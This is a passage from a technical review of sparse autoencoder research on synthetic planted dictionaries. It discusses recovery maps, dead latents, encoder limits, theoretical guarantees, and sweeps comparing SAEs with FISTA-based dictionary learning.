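Sharkey and colleagues wanted some features to be more common than others, and some pairs to occur together. Their generator draws 512 normal random numbers, correlated according to a fixed random covariance matrix, and converts each to its percentile, a value between 0 and 1. It multiplies these values by a factor that decays exponentially along the list of features, then rescales them to get firing probabilities at which five features fire on average.

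The correlations are weaker than they sound. Once the probabilities are set, each feature fires independently, as Sharkey confirmed to a commenter, so two features can be correlated only if their probabilities rise and fall together from sample to sample. Even if the two probabilities were perfectly correlated, the features would coincide only about a third more often than by chance. (For a percentile u, the average of u² is 1/3, while the square of the average is 1/4.) This matters because correlated features can favor a wrong dictionary. In the synthetic experiments in *Sparse but Wrong* (2025), SAEs with too few active latents mixed correlated features and reconstructed the data better than an SAE with the correct directions. An SAE trained on the 2022 data had very little opportunity to do this.

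Each SAE had a ReLU encoder and a decoder with unit-length columns. Its loss was

|x − x̂|²/d + (λ/M)(z₁ + z₂ + … + z_M)

Multiplying through by d gives the general form of the loss, with a penalty of dλ/M on each unit of activity. This penalty depends on the width of the SAE as well as on λ, which caused some confusion later.

### Where recovery was nearly complete

The map shows the best-match cosine averaged over the planted features. Random directions would average about 0.2 at this size. At matched width, Sharkey and colleagues found good recovery for a sparsity penalty λ between roughly 0.03 and 0.3. With a weaker penalty, too many latents fire, and an SAE can reconstruct the data well without finding the dictionary. As the penalty increases beyond this range, too few latents fire, until eventually none do.

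The acceptable penalties span a tenfold range partly because cosine similarity doesn't measure the shrinkage that the L1 penalty causes. If an SAE has learned the right direction for a feature and the input contains only that feature, with strength a, the loss is lowest when the latent's value is a minus half the penalty coefficient. At the upper end of the good range the coefficient is 0.15, so the SAE underestimates strengths by 0.075 and misses the 7.5% of firings that are weaker than that. Sharkey later listed this underestimation among the unsolved problems of SAEs.

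With λ fixed at 0.1, recovery was almost complete at every width from 512 to 4,096 latents (one to eight per planted feature), and the score fell only slowly as the SAE got wider. Sharkey and colleagues took this as encouragement to make SAEs wide enough and not worry much about surplus latents. But the score can't penalise surplus latents, because it uses at most 512 of the 4,096, one for each planted feature, and doesn't depend on what the other 3,584 have learned.

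When the SAE is too narrow, the score has to fall because some features have no latent of their own. The score alone isn't enough to tell what the SAE did instead. With 256 latents, an SAE that learned half the features exactly and ignored the rest would score about 0.59, while one that merged all the features in pairs would score 0.71. A commenter asked to see the distribution of cosines behind the averages, which would have distinguished these cases.

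### The diagonal on the map

When Sharkey and colleagues varied the sparsity penalty λ and the SAE width M together, the region of good recovery ran diagonally across the map. Wider SAEs seemed to need larger penalties, so a researcher would have to tune the two together.

Charlie Steiner, commenting on the report, found this odd because adding useless latents to an SAE shouldn't change the point at which the penalty becomes too strong, unless the code divided the loss by the number of latents somewhere. The code did this, but the write-up hadn't mentioned it. With λ fixed at 0.1, the effective penalty on activity is 0.05 for 512 latents but only about 0.006 for 4,096, which is less than half the lowest effective penalty in the good range. The slow decline at large widths may therefore have come from too weak a penalty, so it is poor evidence that extra latents do harm.

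Cunningham and Smith (2023) reproduced the synthetic maps in *Conjecture's Sparse Coding in Toy Models* and published their code, since the original code was proprietary. In their next post, *Conjecture's Sparse Coding in Small Transformers* (2023), they traced the diagonals to the division by M in the loss. Without it, the lines became vertical, and one value of λ suited a broad range of widths. Sharkey later called the division "pretty silly". The apparent joint dependence on width and penalty was therefore mostly a result of how the loss was written.

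### Guessing the width from the losses

Since m is unknown for a language model, Sharkey and colleagues proposed three signs that an SAE has the right width and penalty. They tested these signs on the planted dictionary, then looked for them in SAEs trained on 1,024-dimensional activations from an inner layer of a six-layer language model with 31 million parameters.

One sign is that the losses become "sticky". If an SAE has found the planted directions, its codes are already about as sparse as they can be, so a somewhat higher λ doesn't change the reconstruction error or the total activity much. Both stay flat until the penalty is so strong that the SAE starts dropping features, and the reconstruction error jumps. An SAE with too few latents has no flat stretch, because it can only get sparser by reconstructing worse.

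On synthetic data at matched width, the flat stretches of the two losses overlapped where recovery was good. Finding the right width this way was harder. Sharkey and colleagues took the logarithm of each loss, standardised it, added the two and looked for peaks on a map of the sum. They admitted the map was difficult to read, and by early 2023 they had marked the method as deprecated in the slides of *Minor sparse coding update*.

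The language model's map had no obvious peaks. The combined loss dropped sharply at around 1,024 latents and was flat at around 32,000. Activations in this kind of layer are mostly positive, so an SAE with one latent for each of the 1,024 dimensions could copy most of its input. This copying, rather than the number of features, may explain the drop.

### Dead latents

A latent is dead if it never fires. Once every planted feature has a latent, a surplus latent has nothing of its own to represent. It could duplicate another latent exactly without raising the loss, since two latents at half strength incur the same L1 penalty as one at full strength. But a slightly less accurate copy does raise the loss, so training tends to silence it. One estimates m by widening the SAE until latents start to die.

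Sharkey and colleagues counted a latent as dead on synthetic data if it hadn't fired in the last 500 batches of 256 samples. They found almost no dead latents when M was at most m. The largest SAE with the strongest penalty and no dead latents had 512 latents and a λ of 0.177, well inside the good range. On this data, using dead latents to choose the width and penalty gave correct values for both.

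In the language model layer that Sharkey and colleagues showed, no latents died, even in the SAE with 102,400 of them. They suggested, very tentatively, that the model held more than 100,000 features, about 400 for each of the 256 dimensions it uses to pass information between layers. Sharkey later regretted publishing the number because readers made too much of it. There are other possible explanations for the lack of dead latents. Sharkey strongly suspects that these SAEs were undertrained. The division by M may also have contributed, because for the same λ it made the penalty per unit of activity a hundred times smaller in the widest SAE than in one with 1,024 latents.

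Latents can also die for reasons other than surplus width. Bricken and colleagues found that some latents stopped firing during training, and that resetting them to match poorly reconstructed samples let an SAE of the same width represent more features. Dead latents therefore don't show that the SAE has no more features to find.

### Agreement with a larger dictionary

The third sign is agreement between SAEs of different widths, which doesn't depend on the loss. There are many wrong dictionaries and only one right one, so two SAEs that agree are probably both right. The procedure is to train SAEs of several widths, find the most similar latent in a larger SAE for each latent in a smaller one, and average the cosine similarities.

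Sharkey and colleagues worked through the possible cases:

- If both SAEs have the right width, both learn the planted dictionary and agree almost perfectly.
- If the smaller one is too small, it learns blends of features, or only the common ones, and agreement should be lower.
- If only the larger one is too large, it contains the planted dictionary plus some dead latents. The comparison ignores the extra latents, so agreement stays high.
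- If both are too large, the smaller one has dead latents too. These have stopped at arbitrary directions with no counterpart in the larger SAE, and they pull the average down.

Agreement should therefore peak when the smaller SAE has exactly m latents, and Sharkey and colleagues reported that it did. But according to a footnote in *Explaining "Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders"*, the same plot shows high agreement over a wide area, apparently highest at half the true width, with λ at about 0.18. The explanation given there is that a narrow SAE learns the most common features one by one instead of blending them. Each of its latents then has a counterpart in any larger SAE, and the features it lacks don't enter the average. If this is right, high agreement is decent evidence that the smaller SAE's latents are real features, but weak evidence that it has learned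 every feature.

On the language model, agreement between SAEs never rose above about 0.4. Random directions in 1,024 dimensions would give at most about 0.15, so the SAEs overlapped somewhat, but most of their directions differed.

*Conjecture's Sparse Coding in Small Transformers* showed, on a much smaller model, that the cosines behind such an average can form two groups. Some latents had nearly identical counterparts in the larger SAE. The others had cosines of around 0.25 to 0.4, as random directions would in that model's 128 dimensions. Both groups grew as the SAEs got wider, but the second grew faster. More training raised the agreement between dictionaries, but too slowly to show whether they would ever converge.

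### Anthropic's parallel search

Researchers at Anthropic working on the same problem found the same difference between synthetic and real data. Tristan Hume commented on the report that they had seen clear "elbows" (sharp bends) in the loss curve on synthetic data but hadn't yet found any on real data. Hume called this one of the important unsolved problems. Anthropic's planted features were uncorrelated and equally common, so their test was even easier than Conjecture's.

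A few months later, Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — May 2023* described another way to choose the width, by counting the information needed to store both the dictionary and the codes. A wider dictionary takes more bits, but it can make the codes sparser, so they need fewer bits. The researchers planted dictionaries in 32 dimensions and used a classical dictionary-learning algorithm instead of an SAE. Dictionaries with exactly the planted number of features gave the best trade-offs between error and total information, and also had the best recovery scores.

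This method also didn't carry over to SAEs trained on a one-layer language model. Bricken and colleagues found that the total information didn't generally track how interpretable or how sparse the latents were. An SAE with hundreds of active latents per sample could have a lower total than a much sparser one. They also noticed that features kept splitting into more specific ones as the SAE got wider, and suggested there might be no correct number of features to find.

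That would explain why all of these signs were clear on synthetic data and faint or absent on real data. Each is meant to detect a special width, which a planted dictionary has by construction. Undertraining and noise could also explain the weak results on real data, and the 2022 experiments can't distinguish between these explanations.

### An easy corner of the problem

The synthetic part of the report was large for its time. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso point out that toy experiments typically use fewer than ten features. But every SAE on the main maps was trained on the same kind of dictionary, at one size and one density, and the problem was easy.

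With the dictionary known, the L1 boundary for five active features out of 512 is at about 31 dimensions, and the data had 256. Interference between features was also weak. When an SAE measures how strongly a sample points along one planted direction, the other active features add an error with a standard deviation of about 0.08, compared with an average active feature strength of 0.5. Several commenters objected that two features per dimension was too few, and Sharkey agreed that strong interference was clearly the right regime for real networks. The early 2023 slides used eight features per dimension, still with 512 features.

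Sharkey and colleagues also didn't vary the number of samples. For α = 0.5 and such a low density, AMP's theoretical threshold is roughly two samples per feature, or a little over 1,000 samples. The 500 batches used to check for dead latents contain 128,000 samples, or 250 per feature if none were repeated. Any jump in recovery would have come in the first few batches of training, so a map of finished SAEs can't show it. They tested only one problem size, so their results also can't show whether such a jump gets steeper as the problem grows.

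The 2026 experiments cover much of this missing ground, with sweeps over samples, dimensions and sparsity and with far more features per dimension.

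## What can be proved about a one-pass encoder

AMP finds a sparse code in rounds, each of which removes some of the interference left by the last, while an SAE's encoder makes only one pass. If SAEs fall short of the theoretical recovery curve, this encoder is an obvious possible cause, and there are now theorems about what it can't do. But a proof that the encoder gets the codes wrong doesn't show that the SAE has learned the wrong dictionary.

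### Exact codes are out of reach

O'Neill and colleagues proved that if features outnumber dimensions and at least two can fire together, no encoder of this kind gets every code exactly right. They assume that d is at least k log(m/k) and that the planted directions are spread out well enough for compressed sensing to work, so a slower method could find the codes. The one-pass encoder therefore has a nonzero amortisation gap even on problems that a slower method could solve.

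To prove this, take the m latents that should match the m features, and let Gᵢⱼ be the amount by which one unit of feature j raises latent i before the nonlinear step. The matrix G is the encoder matrix times the planted dictionary.

- If feature i fires alone, latent i has to equal its strength, so Gᵢᵢ = 1. Every other latent has to end up at zero, which ReLU allows as long as Gⱼᵢ is zero or negative.
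- If features i and j fire together, latent i receives aᵢ + Gᵢⱼaⱼ and still has to equal aᵢ. So Gᵢⱼ must be exactly zero.
- Repeating this for every pair makes G the identity matrix, which has rank m. But every sample passes through d dimensions, so the rank of G is at most d. If m is greater than d, this is impossible.

Extra latents don't help, since the argument depends only on the m matched ones. Offsets don't help either. TopK and JumpReLU leave the values they keep unchanged, so they have the same problem.

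O'Neill and colleagues illustrate this with three features in a plane, at most two of them active. Each code is a point in three-dimensional space that lies on one of three flat faces meeting at a corner. Mixing the features flattens the three faces onto the plane, and the encoder has to fold the plane back onto those faces. The encoder's matrix can tilt and stretch the plane but not bend it, and its ReLU can only set negative coordinates to zero.

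For example, let the three directions point 120 degrees apart. Every sample then lies between two of them, so it has exactly one nonnegative code with at most two active features. An encoder that measures how far the sample points along each direction recovers the correct strength when only one feature fires. But if two features fire with strength 1, each lowers the other's measurement by 0.5, so both latents come out at 0.5. Doubling the encoder's weights would correct this pair, but a feature firing alone with strength 1 would then come out at 2.

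In this example the right two latents fire, and only their values are wrong. The theorem doesn't rule out an encoder that always picks the right latents. If every active feature has a strength of at least 1 and interference always stays below 0.5, a threshold of 0.5 picks them. A least-squares fit on the chosen columns would then give the exact strengths.

The theorem also doesn't give the size of the gap, but a simple calculation provides a rough estimate. Suppose the features are uncorrelated and have equal variance. A sample has only d independent numbers, so the squared correlations between the m features and their best linear estimates add up to d, an average of d/m. With four features per dimension, the average is 0.25 before the nonlinear step. The nonlinear step has to improve on this by silencing latents that respond only to interference, which is easier when few features fire. So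 the only sharp boundary is at m = d. Beyond it, exact codes are impossible, and the linear part of the encoder gets worse gradually as m grows.

The amortisation-gap theorem is compatible with earlier proofs by Rangamani and colleagues (2018) and Nguyen and colleagues (2019) that shallow autoencoders can recover sparse codes. O'Neill and colleagues explain that these earlier results are local, since they assume encoder weights that start close to the true dictionary. The earlier results also assume codes drawn from a random distribution, and they guarantee only approximately right values or a high probability of finding the right active features. The amortisation-gap theorem concerns recovering the exact values of every possible k-sparse code. It does not apply to encoders with several layers or repeated steps, because they can refine their first estimate.

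This explanation is convincing, but O'Neill and colleagues call their theorem "worst-case", which makes the failure sound rarer than it is. In a random dictionary, nearly every pair of directions overlaps a little, so slightly wrong values are normal, and the earlier theorems allow for them.

### Sixteen features in eight dimensions

O'Neill and colleagues measured the gap on synthetic data built from 16 features in eight dimensions, with three features active per sample. They compared the standard SAE encoder with a multilayer perceptron (MLP) encoder, which adds a hidden layer. They also tried per-sample inference, which finds each sample's code by gradient descent. One variant used a dictionary that an SAE had already learned, while the other, called sparse coding, learned its own dictionary too.

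They ran the experiment in three versions, which differ in what the learner knows:

| Known to the learner | Result |
|---|---|
| True codes | The best MLP reached a code correlation of about 0.6, roughly 0.1 above the SAE encoder |
| True dictionary | MLPs scored nearly 10% above the SAE encoder; per-sample inference did best, at about 0.75 |
| Neither | Sparse coding gave codes over 10% better than the other methods; sparse coding and MLPs gave dictionaries about 10% better than the SAE's |

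Training the encoder directly on the known codes rules out a bad dictionary as the cause of its errors. The SAE encoder still performs worse than a network with one more layer. The negative strengths in this data put every ReLU encoder at a disadvantage, so the differences between encoders are more informative than their absolute scores.

The version with nothing known in advance is closest to real use. It had 1,024 training samples, or 64 per feature. Per-sample inference gave the best codes with the true dictionary, but with the SAE's own dictionary it did only about as well as the SAE encoder. This suggests that training with a poor encoder had damaged the SAE's directions, which then limited the quality of the codes.

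But the 10% difference between dictionaries is weak evidence on its own. In eight dimensions, 16 random directions already have an average best-match cosine of about 0.68. A classical dictionary-learning program that O'Neill and colleagues tried also beat all their own implementations on both codes and dictionaries, so none of their methods was close to its limit.

When the comparison was repeated for other values of m and d, with three and with nine active features, sparse coding gave better codes than the SAE in almost every case. Its lead was largest where compressed sensing predicts that the codes are recoverable. One would expect this if the encoder is the bottleneck, because better inference can't recover codes that the samples don't determine.

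A larger run used 500,000 samples and 1,000 features in 200 dimensions, with 20 features active per sample. It covered only the version with known codes. The MLPs' lead over the SAE encoder was slightly bigger than in the small experiment, which O'Neill and colleagues attribute to the larger scale. But α also fell from 0.5 to 0.2, which alone should make a one-pass encoder worse.

They also tried making some features much more common and stronger than others, following a Zipf law. With known codes, the MLPs' score rose from about 0.6 to 0.8, and with a known dictionary, the best score rose from 0.75 to 0.85. With neither known, scores fell from 0.7–0.8 to 0.5–0.6, probably because the rare features appeared in few examples and were weak when they did, which made the dictionary harder to learn.

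### Wrong codes from nearly right directions

*Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) shows much more clearly that SAEs can learn similar directions but produce different codes. Nelson and colleagues trained SAEs from different random starts on synthetic data with 4,096 features in 768 dimensions, at matched width. The SAEs used a version of TopK that keeps the largest values of either sign, which suits data with negative strengths. The dictionaries agreed well, with a mean cosine of 0.935 between matched columns, but of the latents that fired in at least one of two SAEs, on average only 49% fired in both. When Nelson and colleagues kept the same dictionaries but replaced the encoders with orthogonal matching pursuit, a per-sample method, the overlap rose to 91%.

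They measured agreement between runs and didn't compare the columns with the planted directions. But when the features are independent, separate runs are unlikely to agree this closely on wrong directions.

Nelson and colleagues also trained SAEs with an encoder that refines its code in five steps. Agreement between dictionaries rose to 0.999, and overlap between codes rose to 99.7%. So the single pass had also lowered the agreement between dictionaries, but far less than the overlap between codes.

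The decoder can learn the correct directions even when the codes are inaccurate, because training averages over many samples. If a latent's activation is always half the feature's true strength, the best decoder column for it is twice as long but points the same way. Its direction changes only if the errors correlate with particular other features.

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, reach a similar conclusion in theory. They study an SAE whose decoder is the transpose of its encoder, with no offsets and no sparsity penalty. By their first theorem, the planted dictionary minimises the loss when its directions form opposite pairs or regular shapes, such as three directions 120 degrees apart. But the codes still shrink or vanish. With activities of 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3 in the 120-degree case, the SAE's codes are 0.3, 0 and 0.

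The encoder causes only part of this loss. Equal amounts of the three directions cancel, so activities of 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3 give the same sample as 0.4, 0.2 and 0, and no method could tell the two apart. The sparsest code has activities of 0.4 and 0.2, which the single pass reduces to 0.3 and 0. In the other example, two opposite features with strengths 1.0 and 0.8 leave only 0.2 in the sample. The encoder recovers that 0.2 correctly, so all of the loss comes from the mixing.

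The theorem also isn't quite right as stated. In the 120-degree case, the SAE underestimates pairs of similar strength, so making all its weights slightly larger lowers the loss whenever such pairs occur. This changes the lengths of the columns but not their directions.

Cui and colleagues derive full recovery, including the codes, only in the limit where the density ρ goes to zero. In that limit, almost every nonempty sample has a single active feature, so no other feature interferes with it. Even then, every pair of planted directions must have a cosine of zero or less. At most 2d directions in d dimensions can meet this condition, so it excludes any α below 0.5. Large random dictionaries also fail it, because about half their pairs have positive cosines. TopK and JumpReLU can tolerate small positive overlaps because they cut off weak responses.

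Cui and colleagues ran a synthetic test with 200 features in 20 dimensions, five times as many features as the condition allows. As the features got sparser, each latent responded to fewer of them. That fits the theory's general idea, but the theory doesn't predict a density at which recovery should suddenly begin.

### Perfect reconstruction from wrong directions

Cui and colleagues also state that, in the sparse limit and at matched width, no other dictionary does as well as the planted one. Their proof works through the case of two perpendicular features, but its extension to all dictionaries fails. An SAE with two opposite latents on each of d perpendicular axes reconstructs every input, whichever way the axes point. If the planted directions form such a set, so that m = 2d, an SAE with a rotated set does equally well and may contain none of them.

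Tang, Saini and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability*, show that such solutions are a general problem. They also assume extreme sparsity, but let the encoder and decoder differ. The loss is then the sum of the SAE's reconstruction errors for each feature on its own, up to terms of order ρ². This sum is zero whenever the SAE reconstructs every planted direction exactly, whatever combination of latents it uses. An SAE with more latents than features can do this in many ways, some of which use none of the planted directions.

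This is a limit on directions, unlike the amortisation gap, and it depends heavily on the sparsity rule. The rotated axes typically need about d active latents to reconstruct one feature. If only one latent may fire, its decoder column has to point along the feature, which removes the ambiguity.

Results on Tang and colleagues' synthetic benchmark are consistent with this. The data has 1,000 features in 768 dimensions, with about ten active per sample, and the SAEs have 16,000 latents. The ReLU SAE had 2,787 active latents per sample and recovered none of the features, while the TopK SAE had 54 active latents per sample and recovered 85% of the features.

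Tang and colleagues also show that when the set of latents that fire for each feature is fixed, the loss is convex in the decoder for a fixed encoder and convex in the encoder for a fixed decoder, but not convex in both together. Training can therefore reach what they call a spurious partial minimum, where changing either one alone doesn't help even though a better solution exists.

Their example has two perpendicular features and two latents. The first latent responds to both features and reconstructs each as an equal blend of the two, while the second latent is dead. The loss is 1, although it could be 0. Turning the first latent towards either feature doesn't help, because one feature's error falls by exactly as much as the other's rises. Lowering the loss requires reviving the second latent, which gives some theoretical support to the common practice of resetting dead latents during training.

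Tang and colleagues proved that every way an encoder can divide the features among the latents has a corresponding partial minimum, provided some latent serves several features, so there are a great many partial minima. The theorem doesn't show how often training ends up in one, and they list the lack of convergence guarantees among their limitations. They also don't derive a number of samples or dimensions at which the bad solutions would disappear.

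Their remedy, feature anchoring, adds a penalty that ties some latents to directions the experimenter already knows. On data where directions overlapped by at most 0.2, they anchored 100 of the 1,000 true directions. Recovery rose from 85.2% to 86.8% for TopK and from 84.7% to 90.7% for BatchTopK. Supplying a random tenth of the true directions should add about 1.5 points by itself, which explains nearly all of the TopK gain but only a quarter of the BatchTopK gain.

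For ReLU SAEs with anchoring, Tang and colleagues report that recovery declines gradually, from 100% with 800 features to 9% with 1,400. These results are too inconsistent to be useful evidence against a sharp threshold. At 1,000 features, they report 85.5% recovery in this set of results but 0% in their main results. They also report 100% recovery alongside an average best match of 0.436, which is impossible with the thresholds of 0.9 or 0.95 that they describe as typical.

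### A guarantee for the directions

In *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs*, Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2026) proved that a one-pass SAE can learn every planted direction. This doesn't conflict with the amortisation gap, because their theorem covers only directions. It assumes that the SAE's output is close to zero, which means that each latent trains independently of the others and the SAE doesn't reconstruct anything.

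The training method Group Bias Adaptation controls how often each latent fires. It lowers a latent's offset if the latent fires more often than its target, and raises the offset if the latent hardly ever fires. Different groups of latents have different target frequencies, from very high to very low. The idea is that a latent learns a feature most reliably if it fires about as often as the feature occurs.

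The proof covers a simpler version with one group, a fixed offset and a smooth approximation to ReLU. Let p be the fraction of samples on which a latent fires. Leaving out logarithmic factors and small adjustments to the exponents, the main conditions are:

- The planted directions have independent normal entries, and k stays constant as m grows.
- All features are about equally common and often strong enough to matter. No feature accompanies another in more than a small fraction of its appearances, far below 1/√m.
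- The firing rate p is at least 1/m and at most the smallest of m^(−(1+1/k)/2), m^(−2/k) and d/m.
- The width M is at least m/pᵏ.

Under these conditions, a fixed number of training steps very probably gives every planted direction a latent whose cosine similarity with it approaches 1 as the problem grows.

Even at the highest firing rate allowed, the width condition requires about m³ latents for three active features and about m^5.5 for eight. For 256 features with eight active, that is about 18 trillion latents. The proof needs so many because the latents start out random, and for every feature, at least one must already point clearly towards it.

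With 128 features and three active per sample, the theorem would require about two million latents, but Chen and colleagues found high recovery with only 512 over a wide range of firing rates. The guarantee is good evidence that a one-pass encoder doesn't prevent an SAE from learning the correct directions, but it doesn't help much in estimating how wide the SAE has to be. It also doesn't cover data in which some features are much rarer than others or fire only together with a parent feature, as in SynthSAEBench.

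Chen and colleagues tested the full method, Group Bias Adaptation, on 128 features in 42 dimensions with 8,192 latents. Half the samples had three active features and half had 20. The method found every feature direction with a cosine of at least 0.9. TopK found 98% with 20 active latents but only 24% with 30. Group Bias Adaptation also depended on its settings, and a poorly chosen range of firing rates reduced its recovery to 4%.

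The theory has a transition at d ≈ √m in how closely a latent's firing rate must match its feature's frequency. When d is above √m, a latent can fire much more often than its feature occurs and still learn it, up to roughly the square root of the feature's frequency. Below √m, the range of firing rates that work narrows as d shrinks. Experiments with 128 and with 65,536 features showed the wide and the narrow range as predicted. This transition is not a jump in recovery, and the main synthetic tests all have d above √m. The theorem gives no minimum number of samples per feature, so it has no counterpart to the jump at 3.841 that physicists calculated for AMP.

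## Sweeps over dimension, sample count and dictionary size

No theorem about trained SAEs gives the number of samples at which recovery should begin, so researchers have to measure it. Barin-Pacela and colleagues come closest to directly testing the predicted transitions. They varied the number of dimensions, training samples and planted features, and compared SAEs with slower methods on the same data. Per-sample inference with the true dictionary jumps to nearly perfect recovery roughly where theory predicts. The SAEs show no such jump, and it is harder than it looks to tell whether their encoders or their dictionaries are the cause.

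### The data and the methods

Each sample has exactly k active features. *Data Generation*, part of the code's documentation, normalises the columns of the dictionary, while the preprint normalises the rows. But neither decoder cosine nor code correlation depends on the length of a feature direction.

The training data deliberately omits some feature combinations. One chosen feature is active only alongside features from one half of the dictionary, and a separate test set pairs it with features from the other half. According to the preprint, the remaining features combine freely when the chosen one is inactive. According to the documentation, all training samples use only one half of the dictionary, which would make the directions in the other half impossible to learn. The preprint is probably right, because one SAE learned about 90% of the directions. If so, the restriction affects only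 which features accompany the chosen one, and it should barely change a score averaged over 100 features.

FISTA (a fast iterative shrinkage-thresholding algorithm) finds the code z of a sample x by minimising

½|x − Wz|² + λ(|z₁| + |z₂| + … + |z_M|)

Each round moves the code a small step towards a better reconstruction, then pulls every entry towards zero by a fixed amount and sets the smallest to zero. A momentum term speeds this up. A latent set to zero in one round can become nonzero in a later one, so the algorithm can correct early mistakes. The oracle is this algorithm with the planted dictionary as W.

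DL-FISTA has to learn the dictionary as well. According to *Methods*, another part of the documentation, it alternates between finding codes with FISTA and refitting the dictionary to those codes by least squares. The starting point doesn't matter for finding the codes, because that problem is convex, but learning the dictionary isn't, so a bad start can lead to a bad result.

Barin-Pacela and colleagues compared these two methods with ReLU, TopK, JumpReLU and matching-pursuit SAEs of the same width, trained with the same optimiser settings. Like FISTA, the matching-pursuit SAE takes several steps, but it never revises a value after setting it. Suppose two active features have strengths a₁ and a₂ and their directions have cosine c. If the SAE picks feature 1 first, it gives that feature a value of a₁ + c·a₂, which leaves too little for feature 2. FISTA avoids this error by adjusting both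 values together.

The main score is code correlation. In a second, practical test, a simple classifier uses the codes to predict whether the chosen feature's strength exceeds 0.5.

### More dimensions per feature

One sweep raised α, the ratio of dimensions to features, for dictionaries of 50, 100 and 200 features with 3, 5 or 10 active at once. For a known dictionary of 100 features, the approximate compressed-sensing formula α = 2ρ ln(1/ρ), where ρ is the fraction of features active, predicts a transition at 21 dimensions for k = 3 active features, 30 for k = 5 and 46 for k = 10. The oracle's code correlation rose sharply to nearly 1 around these values, and the rise was steeper for larger dictionaries, as expected if the transition is real.

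The agreement is only loose. At ρ = 0.1, the exact boundary for the L1 method is 33 dimensions, while the approximate formula gives 46, so a curve that follows the formula would rise somewhat later than the exact boundary. The evidence for steepening is also thin, because the grid holds k fixed and a larger m therefore usually means a lower density. Only two pairs of settings keep ρ the same, and in both the larger problem is twice the size of the smaller, which should make the rise only about 1.4 times as steep.

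A more basic limitation is that the oracle is given the dictionary rather than learning it. Its jump supports the already proven theory of decoding with a known dictionary, but is no evidence about the disputed thresholds for learning one. DL-FISTA is more informative about those thresholds because it learns its dictionary. Its curve has the same shape as the oracle's but lies further to the right, so learning the dictionary requires some extra dimensions but doesn't remove the jump.

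The SAEs improved as α rose, then levelled off at code correlations between 0.2 and 0.5. Barin-Pacela and colleagues at first take this as a sign that the one-pass encoder is the bottleneck. It seems unlikely to be the only one, since a one-pass encoder faces less interference as α grows. At α = 0.64, the best linear estimates have a correlation of about 0.8 with the true codes, so a single pass can do better than the SAEs did.

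### More samples

Barin-Pacela and colleagues ran the only sweep over sample count for SAEs on a planted dictionary. They fixed m = 100, k = 10 and d = 47, and increased P from 100 to 100,000, or from one sample per feature to a thousand. The compressed-sensing formula gives d = 46.05, which rounds up to 47, so the sweep is right at the approximate boundary and well above the exact one.

DL-FISTA's code correlation was about 0.5 with 100 samples and about 0.98 with 1,000, and more data made little difference. With 1,000 samples, each feature fired about 100 times. The rise occurred between one and ten samples per feature, a range that includes the counting bound of about 1.27. But a tenfold range is consistent with almost any theory, and a sweep at a single size can't show whether the rise would steepen into a jump at larger sizes.

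The TopK and ReLU SAEs barely changed with the extra data and ended at 0.35 to 0.45. JumpReLU worsened from about 0.45 to below 0.1. Barin-Pacela and colleagues suggest that longer training led it to a poor local solution. The practical test, on new combinations of features, gave the same ranking. Accuracy with DL-FISTA's codes was 88% once it had at least 1,000 samples, against 68% for a linear probe, and every SAE did worse than the probe at every sample count.

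So the SAEs weren't short of data. The same 1,000 samples that let DL-FISTA find the dictionary left them where they were.

A weak sparsity penalty can explain the ReLU result. The penalty during training was 0.0001, a thousand times smaller than the one used for FISTA. Sharkey and colleagues, with features of similar strength, had found good recovery for penalties of roughly 0.015 to 0.15 per unit of activity. The two codebases may scale the loss differently, but even if this one averages the squared error over the 47 dimensions, the penalty is equivalent to only about 0.005. A penalty that weak should let far too many latents fire, and the ReLU SAE did activate about 90% of its latents on a typical sample, when only 10% of the features were present. An SAE with 100 latents can copy a 47-dimensional input without finding any of the features. If copying already makes the loss small, more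 samples won't help, because the loss doesn't strongly favour the planted directions.

This doesn't excuse TopK, which kept the correct number of latents and still levelled off.

### Larger dictionaries

In the third sweep, m grew from 50 to 10,000, with ten features active per sample. According to the preprint, there were 5,000 training samples at every value of m.

The preprint's text also has α held fixed, but its captions have d following the compressed-sensing bound, and these can't both be true. The linear probe settles the matter. If α had stayed at 0.47, a good linear estimate would have kept a code correlation of nearly 0.7 at every size, but the probe's fell to 0.07 at m = 10,000. With d following the bound, the best possible linear estimate there has a correlation of about 0.12, which is much closer. The settings were therefore approximately these, with d rounded up:

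| Planted features m | Dimensions d | α = d/m | Density ρ | Samples per feature P/m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 33 | 0.66 | 0.2 | 100 |
| 100 | 47 | 0.47 | 0.1 | 50 |
| 500 | 79 | 0.16 | 0.02 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 93 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 5 |
| 5,000 | 125 | 0.025 | 0.002 | 1 |
| 10,000 | 139 | 0.014 | 0.001 | 0.5 |

This comparison tests whether methods still work as the dictionary becomes larger, sparser and more crowded while the data stay the same. It doesn't test whether a transition sharpens with size, because all three ratios change from row to row.

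The oracle's code correlation stayed at 0.95 or higher throughout, so the samples still contained enough information to be decoded with the right dictionary. Every method that had to learn the dictionary declined. DL-FISTA worked well up to about 500 features, where its codes gave 92% accuracy on new combinations, compared with 83% for the linear probe. At 10,000 features, its code correlation was only about 0.3. The SAEs stayed between 0.2 and 0.5.

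At m = 5,000, the decoder cosines of both DL-FISTA and the SAEs were between about 0.2 and 0.35. This is no better than chance, since the best match among 5,000 random directions in 125 dimensions has an average cosine of about 0.32. Barin-Pacela and colleagues correctly write that the methods never converge to the right directions, but there is no sign here that the methods learned any directions at all. They conclude that dictionary learning doesn't scale, though the largest problems may have had too few samples.

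The codes at this size were as bad as the directions. The ReLU SAE activated about 120 latents per sample, and only 0.9% of them, or roughly one, matched a feature that was present. JumpReLU activated about 300, with a precision of 0.5%. TopK activated ten, the correct number, with a precision of 3%. The ReLU SAE may have been copying its input, which takes about as many latents as there are dimensions, in this case 125.

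Another sweep varied k, the number of active features, with 1,000 planted features. The oracle again stayed accurate. DL-FISTA beat the linear probe only up to a k of about ten, after which its accuracy fell sharply. At high k, the best single SAE latent was barely better than chance at detecting whether the chosen feature was strong in a new combination.

### Swapping the encoder

To separate the two possible causes, Barin-Pacela and colleagues kept each trained SAE's decoder but replaced its encoder with FISTA to find the codes. If the encoder had been the problem, the scores should have risen nearly to the oracle's.

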